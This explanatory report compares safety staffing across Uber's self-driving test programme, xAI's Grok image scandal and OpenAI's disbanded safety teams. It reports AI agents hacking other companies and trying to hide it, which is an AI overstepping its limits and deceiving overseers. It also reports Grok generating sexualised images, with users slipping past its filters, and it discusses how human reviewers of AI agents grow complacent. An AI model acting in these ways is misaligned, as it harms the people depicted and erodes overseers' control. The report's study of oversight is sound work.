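Experience can mislead an operator about the risk of looking away. Suppose a hazard that needs human action occurs once in every 1,000 hours of driving, and an operator looks away a third of the time. She will miss one hazard in every 3,000 hours on average. After 152 hours, she has about a 95% chance of never having missed one, so looking away seems harmless. But if 254 operators each drive 152 hours this way, they will miss about 13 hazards in total. The company can detect this risk by pooling its operators' data,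 but an individual operator can't learn it from her own shifts.

Complacency only partly explains why Vasquez looked away. A tired or bored monitor may let her eyes wander unintentionally, but starting a television programme before a shift on the road is a choice. The NTSB described the 26.5-second look as deliberate distraction, but also called prolonged distraction a typical effect of complacency. Both can be right, because an operator who no longer expects a failure has less reason to obey a rule against phones. The 18 violations that ATG found with so few checks suggest that other operators were tempted too.

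Managers can become complacent too. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice-chairman, argued in a statement attached to the report that ATG had removed the second operator partly because testing was going well. A long run without serious crashes made the extra operator look unnecessary, but the operators may have helped prevent such crashes.

### What changed afterwards

ATG stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, after an internal and an external review. By then it had changed its staffing and software.

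| Area | At the time of the crash | After testing resumed |
|---|---|---|
| People in each car | One | Two, with the passenger taking notes and also watching the road |
| Checks on attention | Occasional review of video | A camera sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and alerts a supervisor |
| Time at the wheel | Up to 10 hours, with a break after 4.5 | Up to 4 hours a shift, with a break after 2 |
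| Safety management | Head of operations also held the safety duties | Separate safety department led by a specialist |
| Pedestrians | Software did not anticipate mid-block crossings and lost track of reclassified objects | Software anticipates mid-block crossings and keeps each object's history |
| Emergency braking | One-second delay; Volvo's system off | No delay; Volvo's system on |
| Test conditions | Up to 45 mph on an 11.2-mile loop in Tempe | Up to 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh |

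ATG also required at least 30 hours of instruction and evaluation before an operator could drive a test car, and it let any employee ask for testing to stop over a safety concern. Because ATG made all these changes together, no one could tell from a better safety record afterwards which of them had worked. The lower speed alone would have made crashes less likely and less deadly.

The NTSB recommended that ATG finish building a safety management system, a company-wide method for finding risks and checking that controls work. ATG expected this to take four to five years. The other recommendations addressed the lack of outside scrutiny. Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test with a person in the car, so the NTSB called on the state to require an application that included a plan for handling inattentive operators, and to have a group of experts assess each application.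 It also asked the association of state motor vehicle agencies to urge other states to do the same.

The NTSB asked the federal road safety regulator to make companies' safety self-assessments mandatory and to evaluate them. Submission was voluntary at the time, and only 16 companies had filed an assessment, while 62 held permits to test self-driving cars in California alone.

### Would more staff or better training have prevented the death?

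A second operator could have helped by seeing Herzberg and shouting a warning. Police tests found that the car could slow at 0.92 g on that road. From 44 mph, it would have needed about 70 feet to stop, which it covered in 1.1 seconds at that speed. Hard braking could therefore in principle have stopped it in time if it began at least 1.1 seconds before impact. Herzberg entered the neighbouring lane 3.9 seconds before impact, which would have left about 2.8 seconds for the second operator to notice her and shout, and for Vasquez to look up and press the brake.

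That is possible but leaves little margin, and the passenger might have been typing on the laptop at the time. The NTSB used a more cautious cut-off of about two seconds before impact, which would have left the pair less than two seconds to react. Even late braking could have helped, because Herzberg was still walking and a slower car would have given her more time to get out of the way.

A second operator would more likely have prevented the death by making the driver less likely to get distracted. Few people would watch television for 39 minutes at work beside a colleague who was supposed to report them. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond, and such a driver would likely have avoided Herzberg or hit her at a lower speed. The NTSB concluded that removing the second operator reduced the protections against a crash, but it did not claim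 that a second operator would certainly have prevented this one.

The case for better training is weaker. The NTSB ruled out Vasquez's driving experience and her knowledge of the system as factors. She had learned to watch for people crossing mid-block, and she knew the road and the phone rule. More lessons on the dangers of distraction might have helped a little, but regular video checks would have addressed the problem more directly. The expertise gap that mattered was in management, where nobody with a safety background was responsible for asking what would happen if an operator stopped watching.

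Different software might have saved Herzberg even with Vasquez looking down. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements and found that its own emergency braking would have avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. ATG's simulation of its September 2018 software showed the car braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Both companies had an interest in these results, and Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, tested a standard XC90 on a closed course and supported Volvo's result, as the car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

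The car needed a human operator because of its technical limits, and the operator was a poor safeguard in large part because of ATG's decisions about staffing and supervision. A shortage of staff explains less, since ATG had the operators, supervisors and cameras for closer supervision but did not use them that way.

### Individual and company responsibility

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone as the probable cause. It listed ATG's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. By law, the agency's findings do not assign blame.

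Marc Green, a critic of the investigation, considers the ranking inconsistent. In *Death By Uber 4*, he argues that the NTSB correctly described how routine trips erode attention, then treated the person whose attention had eroded as the main cause. He also objects to the term "automation complacency" because it places the fault in the operator's mind. On his website, Visual Expert, he criticizes the police for ignoring evidence that people perform worse supervising a self-driving car than driving one themselves.

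Green is right that ATG could have predicted inattention, and a company that relies on a person for a task people do badly has a duty to compensate for that weakness. His argument is weaker on the television programme, because if Vasquez was watching it, she broke a rule she knew, which is different from losing focus during a dull task.

Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona test programme (Fortune, 2019). Prosecutors treated the company and the operator differently. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the Yavapai County Attorney. In a short letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part but gave no reasons. She returned the rest of the case and recommended an expert analysis of what the operator could have seen.

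In September 2020, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a commentary on the Arizona State Law Journal's website, questions whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation. Vasquez had only about a second once she looked up, but an operator watching the road would have had longer, which weakens that objection.

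Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber shared the blame because it had left her without a second employee, and said of the crash, "It was not a question of if but when". The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", NHPR reported.

The lawyers also disputed which phone she had been looking at. They said she was reading work messages on a company phone on her knee while the television programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat. She had earlier told the NTSB that her own phone was in her purse and that she was using the car's tablet, but the tablet's records showed no such activity. The camera did not show the phone screen, and because of the plea, no jury weighed the two accounts. If she was reading work messages, Uber's share of the responsibility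 would be larger, because its own messages would have been distracting her from the road.

### What carries over to supervising AI systems

People who supervise AI systems today face some of the same pressures. Someone who approves an AI agent's actions may see hundreds of harmless requests in a row and start approving them without reading them. As in Tempe, a human supervisor provides little protection unless somebody checks how that person works. A company can measure how long reviewers spend on each request and occasionally insert a harmful one to see whether they catch it.

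Time pressure is often lower in AI supervision. Vasquez had seconds to act, whereas OpenAI's staff have half an hour to check a serious alert. Software can also hold an agent's action until a person approves it, but a car approaching a pedestrian at 44 mph cannot wait for approval. Reviewers who receive only flagged cases have more to do than an operator watching an empty road, although they can learn to dismiss real alarms if most alarms are false.

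Expertise matters more for AI reviewers than it did for the safety operator in Tempe. Any licensed driver watching the road could have recognised a woman with a bicycle, but a reviewer can read every line of an agent's code and still miss a security flaw. Lawmakers have therefore set competence requirements for human overseers, and researchers have tested training for people who review AI output. Even a well-trained reviewer needs enough time for each case. A company that doubles the number of agents each person watches repeats ATG's decision to spread its operators over more cars.

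## xAI, X and the Grok image scandal

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, people used xAI's chatbot, Grok, to make and publish sexualised images of women and children on X (formerly Twitter). Elon Musk controls both companies. xAI reportedly had only two or three people on its AI safety team for most of 2025, whereas Uber's test division in Tempe had enough operators and supervisors but used them badly. Understaffing may have contributed to the scandal, but there is also good evidence that Musk wanted fewer limits on Grok, and if so, a bigger team might have changed little.

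### Safety cuts at X after 2022

Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. The following June, Australia's eSafety Commissioner, who regulates online safety, used legal powers to make the company disclose how many safety staff it had before and after the sale. eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024) gives these worldwide figures:

| Staff | 27 October 2022 | 31 May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
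| All trust and safety staff, including contractors | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Engineers working on trust and safety | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Content moderators, employees | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Content moderators, contractors | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |
| Public policy staff | 68 | 15 | −78% |

The company also became slower to respond to reports of hateful content. Its median response time rose from 10 to 12 hours for tweets and from 16 to 28 hours for direct messages. The delay for direct messages mattered more because Twitter had no automated tools for finding hate in them and relied entirely on users to report it.

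In eSafety's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*, Commissioner Julie Inman Grant said the cuts "coincided with" the slower responses, but the document does not say that the cuts caused the delays. The workload also grew. The company's totals work out to about 3,100 reports of hateful conduct a day before the sale and 3,800 after it, a rise of 23%. Over the same period, the number of moderators, including contractors, fell by 13%, and either change would lengthen response times.

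Some of the extra reports may have come from Twitter's separate decision to reinstate 6,103 banned accounts, apparently in Australia alone, and give them no additional scrutiny, though it had suspended only 194 of them for hateful conduct. The share of reports the company upheld fell slightly, from 0.86% to 0.75%, so the remaining staff, though slower, don't seem to have judged reports very differently.

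X supplied all these numbers itself, and eSafety found some of its first answers incorrect or incomplete. The numbers also stop in May 2023, so they don't show how many safety staff X had when the Grok images appeared. The loss of engineers is probably the most relevant change, because moderators can review reports of a new kind of abuse, but engineers have to build the tools that detect it. *Elon Musk's xAI under fire for failing to rein in 'digital undressing'*, a January 2026 CNN article by Gold, cites a report by The Information that in November 2025 X laid off half of an engineering team with some trust and safety duties.

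### A small team and a growing product

The figure of two or three people at xAI comes from *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin published in February 2026. Two people familiar with the company gave them the number, which they contrasted with dozens of staff on similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals.

That team's job was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons with Grok. A small group of senior leaders had other safety duties, and X had its own safety staff. So more than three people were in a position to notice the image problem, but it isn't clear that any of them was responsible for dealing with it.

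Three of the senior leaders announced in early December that they were leaving. Gold identifies them as Vincent Stark, head of product safety; Norman Mu, who led a team working on safety in the later stages of training; and Alex Chen, who led work on Grok's personality and behaviour.

xAI, meanwhile, kept extending what Grok could do with pictures. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), an investigation under the country's private-sector privacy law, dates the main steps. In March 2025, users gained the ability to make images by tagging Grok's public account on X, and about a month later they could edit existing images the same way. In July, xAI brought in a model that was better at preserving a person's face. On 23 and 24 December, it added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including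 pictures that other people had posted.

These were four substantial launches in ten months, and each required a new assessment of how people might abuse it. Unlike ChatGPT and Gemini, Grok was built into a large social network, where its account posted generated images in public threads by default.

One person who worked with Grok's image generator told the Post that requests to "undress" someone had been frequent since the spring of 2025, and estimated that Grok fulfilled about 90% of them. The tool had been doing this for months before the three leaders left in December, so their departures can't explain the underlying weakness. Losing them just before the biggest launch may well have slowed the response once the images spread.

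### How many images

The surge began in late December, when many users discovered they could tag Grok under a photograph and have it edit the image to show the person in a bikini. Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-made content, told CNN that the trend may have started with adult performers promoting themselves. Almost immediately, other users made the same requests about women who had never appeared to consent.

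The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. It randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X over 11 days from 29 December, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. With the help of AI, researchers classed 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) as sexualised, and 101 as sexualised images likely to show children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Applied to all 4.6 million images, those shares give about 3 million sexualised images, and about 23,000 that appear to show children.

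Chance alone could move the first estimate by about 1% in either direction and the second, for children, by about 20%, to between roughly 19,000 and 28,000. Misclassification is a bigger risk because it is hard to judge the age of a person in a synthetic picture. Each sampled image stands for about 230 others, so 20 wrong calls would shift the estimate for children by more than 4,000.

The estimate is also easy to overstate. A count of sexualised images doesn't show how many of the people in them were real or had objected. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, but the figure is an estimate rather than a minimum, and it is based on how old people appeared to be, whereas child sexual abuse material is a legal category.

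Two other counts also found that sexualised images were common. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of the posts it reviewed, or 41%, contained sexualised images of women. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) analysed more than 20,000 images from the week around New Year and found people in underwear, bikinis or similar clothing in 53% of them. Someone appeared to be 18 or younger in 2% of the images, but that figure includes people who were fully dressed, so it doesn't conflict with CCDH's much lower share.

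xAI could not offer a figure of its own for its separate Grok app and website. It told the Canadian commissioner that it had no reliable method for counting harmful images there. Without such a count, the company would also have struggled to tell whether any fix was working.

### Where warnings and filters failed

Two people told the Post that X's safety teams repeatedly warned management, in meetings and messages, that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. The staff also found it hard to work out which team at xAI to contact. Gold's sources said that X's safety team had little or no oversight of what Grok posted in public.

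This was largely a problem of authority. X ran the network, while xAI ran the model and the account that published its images. The two had been sister companies under one parent since March 2025, but the people who knew most about abuse on X had no control over the software producing it. Hiring more of them would not have solved this, because the new staff would have had the same trouble finding someone at xAI who could act.

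The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk assessment reports covered Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

X's filters were also poorly suited to the new images. Platforms usually find child abuse pictures by computing a digital fingerprint of each image and comparing it with a database of fingerprints from known illegal material. This method catches known pictures when people share them again, but it misses newly generated ones because their fingerprints aren't in the database.

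Catching new material requires software that recognises what a picture contains, or a check that stops the request before Grok makes an image. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told CNN that developers can build guardrails that detect a child in an image and make the model more cautious. He said these guardrails slow responses, use more computing power and sometimes block harmless requests. The technical limit was therefore in X's existing filters, and xAI could have paid for better ones.

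US law creates another obstacle. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Landers, Cuevas and Craig in the PBS interview *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images* that the law makes no exception for research or testing with illegal imagery. Developers who test whether a model will produce abuse images therefore risk prosecution. This may excuse some gaps in testing, but a company can still check whether its tool will undress consenting adults in images, or whether a detector recognizes a child in an ordinary family photograph.

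### The case that leadership chose looser limits

Several former employees say xAI deliberately relaxed its rules. After Musk left his government post in May 2025, he pressed the company to make Grok more popular and promoted a new metric, "user active seconds", which tracked how long people spent talking to the chatbot. xAI had told staff on several teams to skip sexual material when they labelled data, so that Grok would not learn to make it. Siddiqui and colleagues reported that by that summer the company had dropped this precaution for at least some of them.

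Gold's source said that at a meeting in the weeks before the scandal, Musk "was really unhappy" about restrictions on the image generator. Another former employee said that to Musk "safety means censorship, in a sense", according to Futurism's *Safety Last*. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges in a lawsuit that the company fired him in September 2025, ahead of a safety presentation he planned to give its leaders, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026).

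Most of these people are anonymous, and those who left may have grievances. But their accounts agree with one another and with what Musk did in public. He had praised Grok's "spicy mode" the previous August, and he reposted bikini pictures of himself as the trend took off. When the criticism grew, X restricted image generation to paying users. A commentary on Lawfare, a legal affairs site, pointed out that another company might have taken the tool offline. Grok's average daily downloads rose 72% in the first 19 days of January compared with the same period in December. The increase shows that the company had a commercial reason to be slow in ending the scandal, though it doesn't prove that anyone planned it.

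The speed of the first improvements is also evidence against staffing as the only explanation. The share of sampled images with people in minimal attire had dropped from 53% to about 10% by 13 and 14 January, according to AI Forensics figures cited by the Canadian commissioner. xAI could hardly have recruited and trained a new team in two weeks. Part of the drop may be due to the paywall or a fading craze, but it suggests that the existing staff could do a lot once management wanted it done.

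The argument for more staff is stronger for the images of children. xAI's policy banned the sexualisation of children and pornographic depictions of real people, and Musk publicly defended only the "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans". If he meant it, these images broke a rule that leadership accepted, and a few engineers with time and compute could plausibly have added a detector for them before the December launch.

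Management appears to have tolerated images of adult women in bikinis until governments stepped in. A larger safety team might therefore have prevented many of the estimated 23,000 images of children, but relatively few of the 3 million. xAI chose the size of its safety team. It employed hundreds of "AI tutors" to label Grok's output, so it could presumably have afforded more than three people for safety.

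Evidence of an expertise gap is weaker. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) reported in June that a "college-aged engineer" had run the group that oversees those tutors until an executive from SpaceX's satellite business replaced him. His age doesn't show that he lacked the skills, and training Grok is a different job from testing its safety.

### How Musk and xAI replied

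Musk said in January that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". His statement can be true even if CCDH is right, since an image can sexualise a child without showing nudity. He also said that Grok refuses illegal requests, and that if "adversarial hacking" produced something unexpected, the company would fix the bug immediately.

The companies gave the Canadian commissioner a similar account. They said they began investigating on 28 December and that adversarial users had slipped past the safeguards with innocent-looking words such as "paint" and "floss". Some users surely did this, but when AI Forensics examined 50,000 requests, the common words included "remove", "bikini" and "clothing", which suggests that many people asked directly for what they wanted.

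xAI answered CNN's questions with an automated email reading "Legacy Media Lies". On staffing, Musk responded in February to claims that xAI no longer had a working safety team by saying that safety was everyone's job. He dismissed separate safety departments as a way to soothe outsiders. But distributed staffing works only if someone with a warning can find the person who ought to act on it. X's safety staff could not.

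### Hiring, fixes and investigations in 2026

On 14 January, X announced technical measures to stop Grok's public account from editing real people into revealing clothing. It also said it would block such images where they are illegal. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) cited reports by the next morning that users in Britain, France and Belgium could still generate pictures of real people in swimwear. Engadget reported that 29% of the images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X that day. The Post later found that users in the United States could still make revealing images of real people in the Grok app.

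xAI also began recruiting for its safety team. Its advertisements included a post for someone to build software that detects abuse, spam and threats to children, and another for a manager to handle law enforcement requests. How many people it hired is unclear. It was losing senior staff at the same time, among them Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who had led research and safety work, according to Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). Musk said some of the departures that winter were part of a restructuring to "improve speed of execution", as The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* reported.

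Canada's privacy commissioner was the first to reach a conclusion, finding on 11 June that both companies had broken the law by using people's personal information for sexualised images without valid consent. The companies disagreed and argued that users bear the main responsibility for what they generate. The commissioner acknowledged that the companies had since added several layers of safeguards but considered the complaint unresolved because they had not shown that the safeguards worked.

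The companies rejected his recommendation to suspend the tool until proper protections were in place, according to Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*. They agreed instead to send him quarterly reports and independent audits with evidence of how well the safeguards work. He can't fine them or order them to do more (Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026).

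In the same month, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit AI-made pictures still on the Grok platform. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) mentioned in October that Reuters had found Grok producing sexualised images even when users said the subject had not consented. The article gave no date for Reuters' tests, so they can't show how Grok behaved that autumn.

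Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January and had made no finding by its update of 14 October. It had discovered that some accounts without a verified age could see pornography on X, but this problem was unrelated to the Grok reports and X fixed it. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says the inquiry now focuses on illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent and child abuse material. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

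In *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission announced a further inquiry on 26 January into whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its network. The inquiry was still undecided in early December, when a separate EU ban on AI tools that digitally undress people took effect. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed the ban as much as it needed to enforce its existing rules, because in her view xAI removed its guardrails, or never built them, for speed, edginess and market value.

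## OpenAI's dedicated safety teams, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI has employed far more safety staff than xAI. In July 2023, it promised a large amount of compute for research on controlling future AI systems. Ten months later, it disbanded the main team doing that research. People familiar with the team said it had never come close to getting the promised compute. OpenAI later closed two smaller teams. In July 2026, it divided up the work of a fourth team, but it denies having disbanded that team.

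### The promise of compute

The Superalignment team was meant to work on controlling superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. OpenAI said in *Introducing Superalignment* that such systems could arrive within the decade and that it had no way to steer or control them. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. Leike said most of the company's earlier alignment team had joined, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

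The research plan needed a lot of compute. Developers usually train a model to behave well by having people judge its answers, but people can't reliably judge a system much smarter than they are. The team therefore wanted to build an automated alignment researcher, about as capable as a human one, and run it at a very large scale.

To reach that goal, the team would use AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems and to search for bad behaviour. It would also deliberately train some models to be misaligned, to check whether its tests caught them. This work involves training or running large models, so a few dozen researchers could use far more compute than one would expect for a team of that size.

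OpenAI promised this research "20% of the compute we've secured to date", to be used over the next four years. It called the new team its main research bet but expected many other teams to contribute. Leike said that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire.

### Refused requests

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining staff that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about half a dozen people familiar with the team, who all said it had never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

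The team got its compute through the company's regular budget, which managers revised every quarter. Researchers could also request "flex" compute, extra capacity for projects that came up between budget rounds, but the sources said executives routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. The team published some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the compute shortage had blocked its more ambitious ideas.

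Leike supported this account under his own name. After resigning, he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get compute.

The sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, who returned within days. Sutskever never came back to work, so the team spent more than half its existence without one of its two leaders. According to the sources, he was the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start and was unrelated to Altman's firing.

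Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some may have had grievances. They also had good reasons to withhold their names, since some feared for their jobs and OpenAI's exit agreements at the time let the company take back the shares of former staff who criticised it. Altman said OpenAI had never used that power and was changing the agreements. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions about the compute.

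The refusals alone don't prove that executives treated safety worse than other work. Any research group at an AI company probably asks for more compute than it gets, and Kahn had no refusal rates from other teams for comparison. But the pledge should have protected the team from competing for compute on ordinary terms. If the sources are right, executives kept making the usual trade-offs every quarter regardless of the pledge.

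In April 2026, The New Yorker published an 18,000-word investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that gave a figure for the shortfall. According to a summary, *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, the team's actual compute allocation was between 1% and 2%, often on the oldest hardware. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, describes the article as a history of OpenAI as it relates to Altman's trustworthiness, so the compute figure is one piece of evidence in a much broader case against him.

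The age of the chips matters because old chips do less work. If an old chip does a third of the work of a new one, a team with 2% of the chips, all of them old, has about 0.7% of the computing power.

### What 20% could mean

According to one of Kahn's sources, OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year. Or the team could have received 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the compute in the final year.

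The differences are large because AI companies' compute grows quickly. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the year from July 2023, and the total tripled every year. The tripling is an assumption, not a figure from OpenAI. The table shows the share of each year's total that safety research would receive under five readings of the promise.

| Reading of the pledge | 2023–24 (100 units) | 2024–25 (300 units) | 2025–26 (900 units) | 2026–27 (2,700 units) | All four years |
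|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of all compute, including later growth | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% of the 2023 stock each year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2% |
| 5% of the 2023 stock each year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 1.5% of the 2023 stock for three years, then 15.5% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Nothing for three years, then 20% of the 2023 stock | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% | 0.5% |

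The most generous reading gives 40 times as much compute over four years as any of the last three. It is also the hardest to reconcile with the words "secured to date", unless OpenAI had already signed contracts for most of the capacity it would receive later. Readers who remember only "20% of compute" will probably assume the reading in the first row, though the full wording fits the others better.

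Because OpenAI's total compute has grown since 2023, the company could have devoted just 0.6% of that total to this research in 2025–26 and still kept a promise to use 5% of its 2023 compute stock each year.

It is harder to say whether the team's own budget was consistent with the pledge. The testimony that the team never got close to 20% of the 2023 stock rules out the second row but not the third, under which nobody would have expected 20% in the first year.

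The New Yorker's figure of 1% to 2% could settle the matter only if it is clear what it is a share of. If it is a share of the 2023 stock, it is less than half of the 5% a year that an even split required. If it is a share of OpenAI's compute at the time, it is closer to the required amount, because 5% of the 2023 stock would have fallen to about 2% of the total by May 2024 if the growth in the example were smooth. In that case, the team would still have been short for most of its existence, but by less than the comparison with 20% suggests.

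Despite the ambiguity, OpenAI should have given the team a schedule. The company couldn't miss a four-year total with no yearly minimum until July 2027, so the pledge gave the team no claim to compute in any particular quarter. Delay also let the company give up a smaller share of its compute. In the example, 20 units would have taken a fifth of its compute in the first year but less than 1% in the fourth.

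Compute in the fourth year was much less useful to the researchers than compute earlier on, because they hoped to solve the problem within four years and needed early experiments to decide which later ones to run. If OpenAI meant to provide most of the compute at the end, it could have told them so that they could plan for it.

### Who was supposed to get the compute

OpenAI later answered the complaint differently, telling US senators in a 2024 letter that it had committed at least 20% of its secured computing resources to AI safety over several years. It wrote that the commitment was always meant to apply to "safety efforts happening across our company, not just to a specific ...", and that the company was still honouring it.

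The original announcement partly supports this. In it, OpenAI dedicated the compute to a problem rather than a team, and said that many teams would contribute. Critics who say the 20% belonged to the Superalignment team are claiming more than OpenAI wrote.

But the letter also broadened the purpose of the pledge. In 2023, OpenAI pledged the compute for superintelligence alignment and said the new team's work was in addition to its existing efforts to make ChatGPT safer and to prevent misuse, bias and disinformation. If the pledge covers AI safety in general, compute used for those existing efforts counts towards it.

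The change matters because routine safety work can use a lot of compute. OpenAI's estimated overhead for monitoring is roughly 20%, so in the last year of the example, monitoring 100 units of model activity, less than 4% of the total, would take about 20 units. This monitoring would use as much compute as the entire four-year pledge under its less demanding interpretations, and none of that compute would go to experiments on superintelligence.

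Monitoring is not what OpenAI promised in 2023, though it is valuable and a company might reasonably prefer it to speculative research. To show that it kept its original promise, OpenAI would need to publish how much compute was in the 2023 stock, how much it has since used for superintelligence alignment, and which teams used it. Some later proposals for a fixed safety share define the total in advance to avoid this kind of dispute.

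### Four teams

The Superalignment team was the first of four safety-related groups that OpenAI closed or reorganised.

| Team | Main work | Size | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Research on controlling AI much smarter than people | About 25 | Disbanded in May 2024; staff moved to other teams |
| AGI Readiness | Policies to help OpenAI and society prepare for AGI | Unknown | Disbanded in October 2024 as its leader resigned |
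| Mission Alignment | Explaining and promoting OpenAI's mission inside and outside the company | About half a dozen | Disbanded in February 2026; staff moved to other teams |
| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks from models and designing ways to contain them | Unknown | Work divided by subject at the end of July 2026; OpenAI denies disbanding it |

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for systems that can do most economically valuable work as well as people. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reported that Miles Brundage, a long-serving researcher, led the AGI Readiness team. *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*, a post from The Obsolete Newsletter, described the team's end as part of OpenAI's continued shift away from its original focus on safety.

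The four teams did very different work, so they can't be added together to measure OpenAI's safety effort. Mission Alignment worked mostly on communication and would not count as a safety team under the narrow definition some estimates use. AGI Readiness advised on policy. Only Superalignment and Preparedness worked directly on the technical problem of preventing a model from causing a catastrophe.

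Closing a team does not by itself reduce the number of people who work on safety. OpenAI had the same researchers immediately after it disbanded Superalignment, and its losses came from individual researchers choosing to leave.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, estimated that its AGI safety staff had fallen from about 30 to about 16 that year (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Those who left included John Schulman, a co-founder. Kokotajlo said the exits were uncoordinated and that people were "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products.

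Kokotajlo had left four months earlier, so his count presumably relied on friends who were still there, but it is close to the 15 technical safety researchers McAleese estimated OpenAI had in 2025. Kokotajlo also said some of the remaining staff had moved to teams where they could do similar work, so at least part of the research outlasted the team.

Some AI researchers thought the losses mattered little. Goldman cites Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun among those who considered fears of human extinction overblown and AGI decades away. On that view, OpenAI was right to move people from work on hypothetical systems to work on the models it was selling. The argument was weaker by the summer of 2026, when, as NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported, OpenAI's own agents hacked into other companies and tried to hide what they had done. Goldman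 also notes that some of the best methods for controlling current models came from people who were studying future ones.

### The dispute over Preparedness

In December 2025, OpenAI was looking for one person to run its preparedness work. By the end of July 2026, it had divided responsibility for that work among senior staff in existing teams, with separate people in charge of biological risk and cybersecurity. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the Preparedness team. OpenAI reportedly described the change as streamlining ahead of a public share sale, and nobody appears to have lost their job.

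OpenAI disputes the Financial Times report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web. The spokesperson said the company has research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up the development of better models. All report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

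OpenAI and the Financial Times agree on who is responsible for each subject but disagree on whether the arrangement still amounts to a team. Neither gives the details needed to settle this. OpenAI's description is fair if the subject leads share a budget, plan their tests together and produce a joint assessment, but the Financial Times is closer to the truth if they work in different teams and meet only when a model is ready for release.

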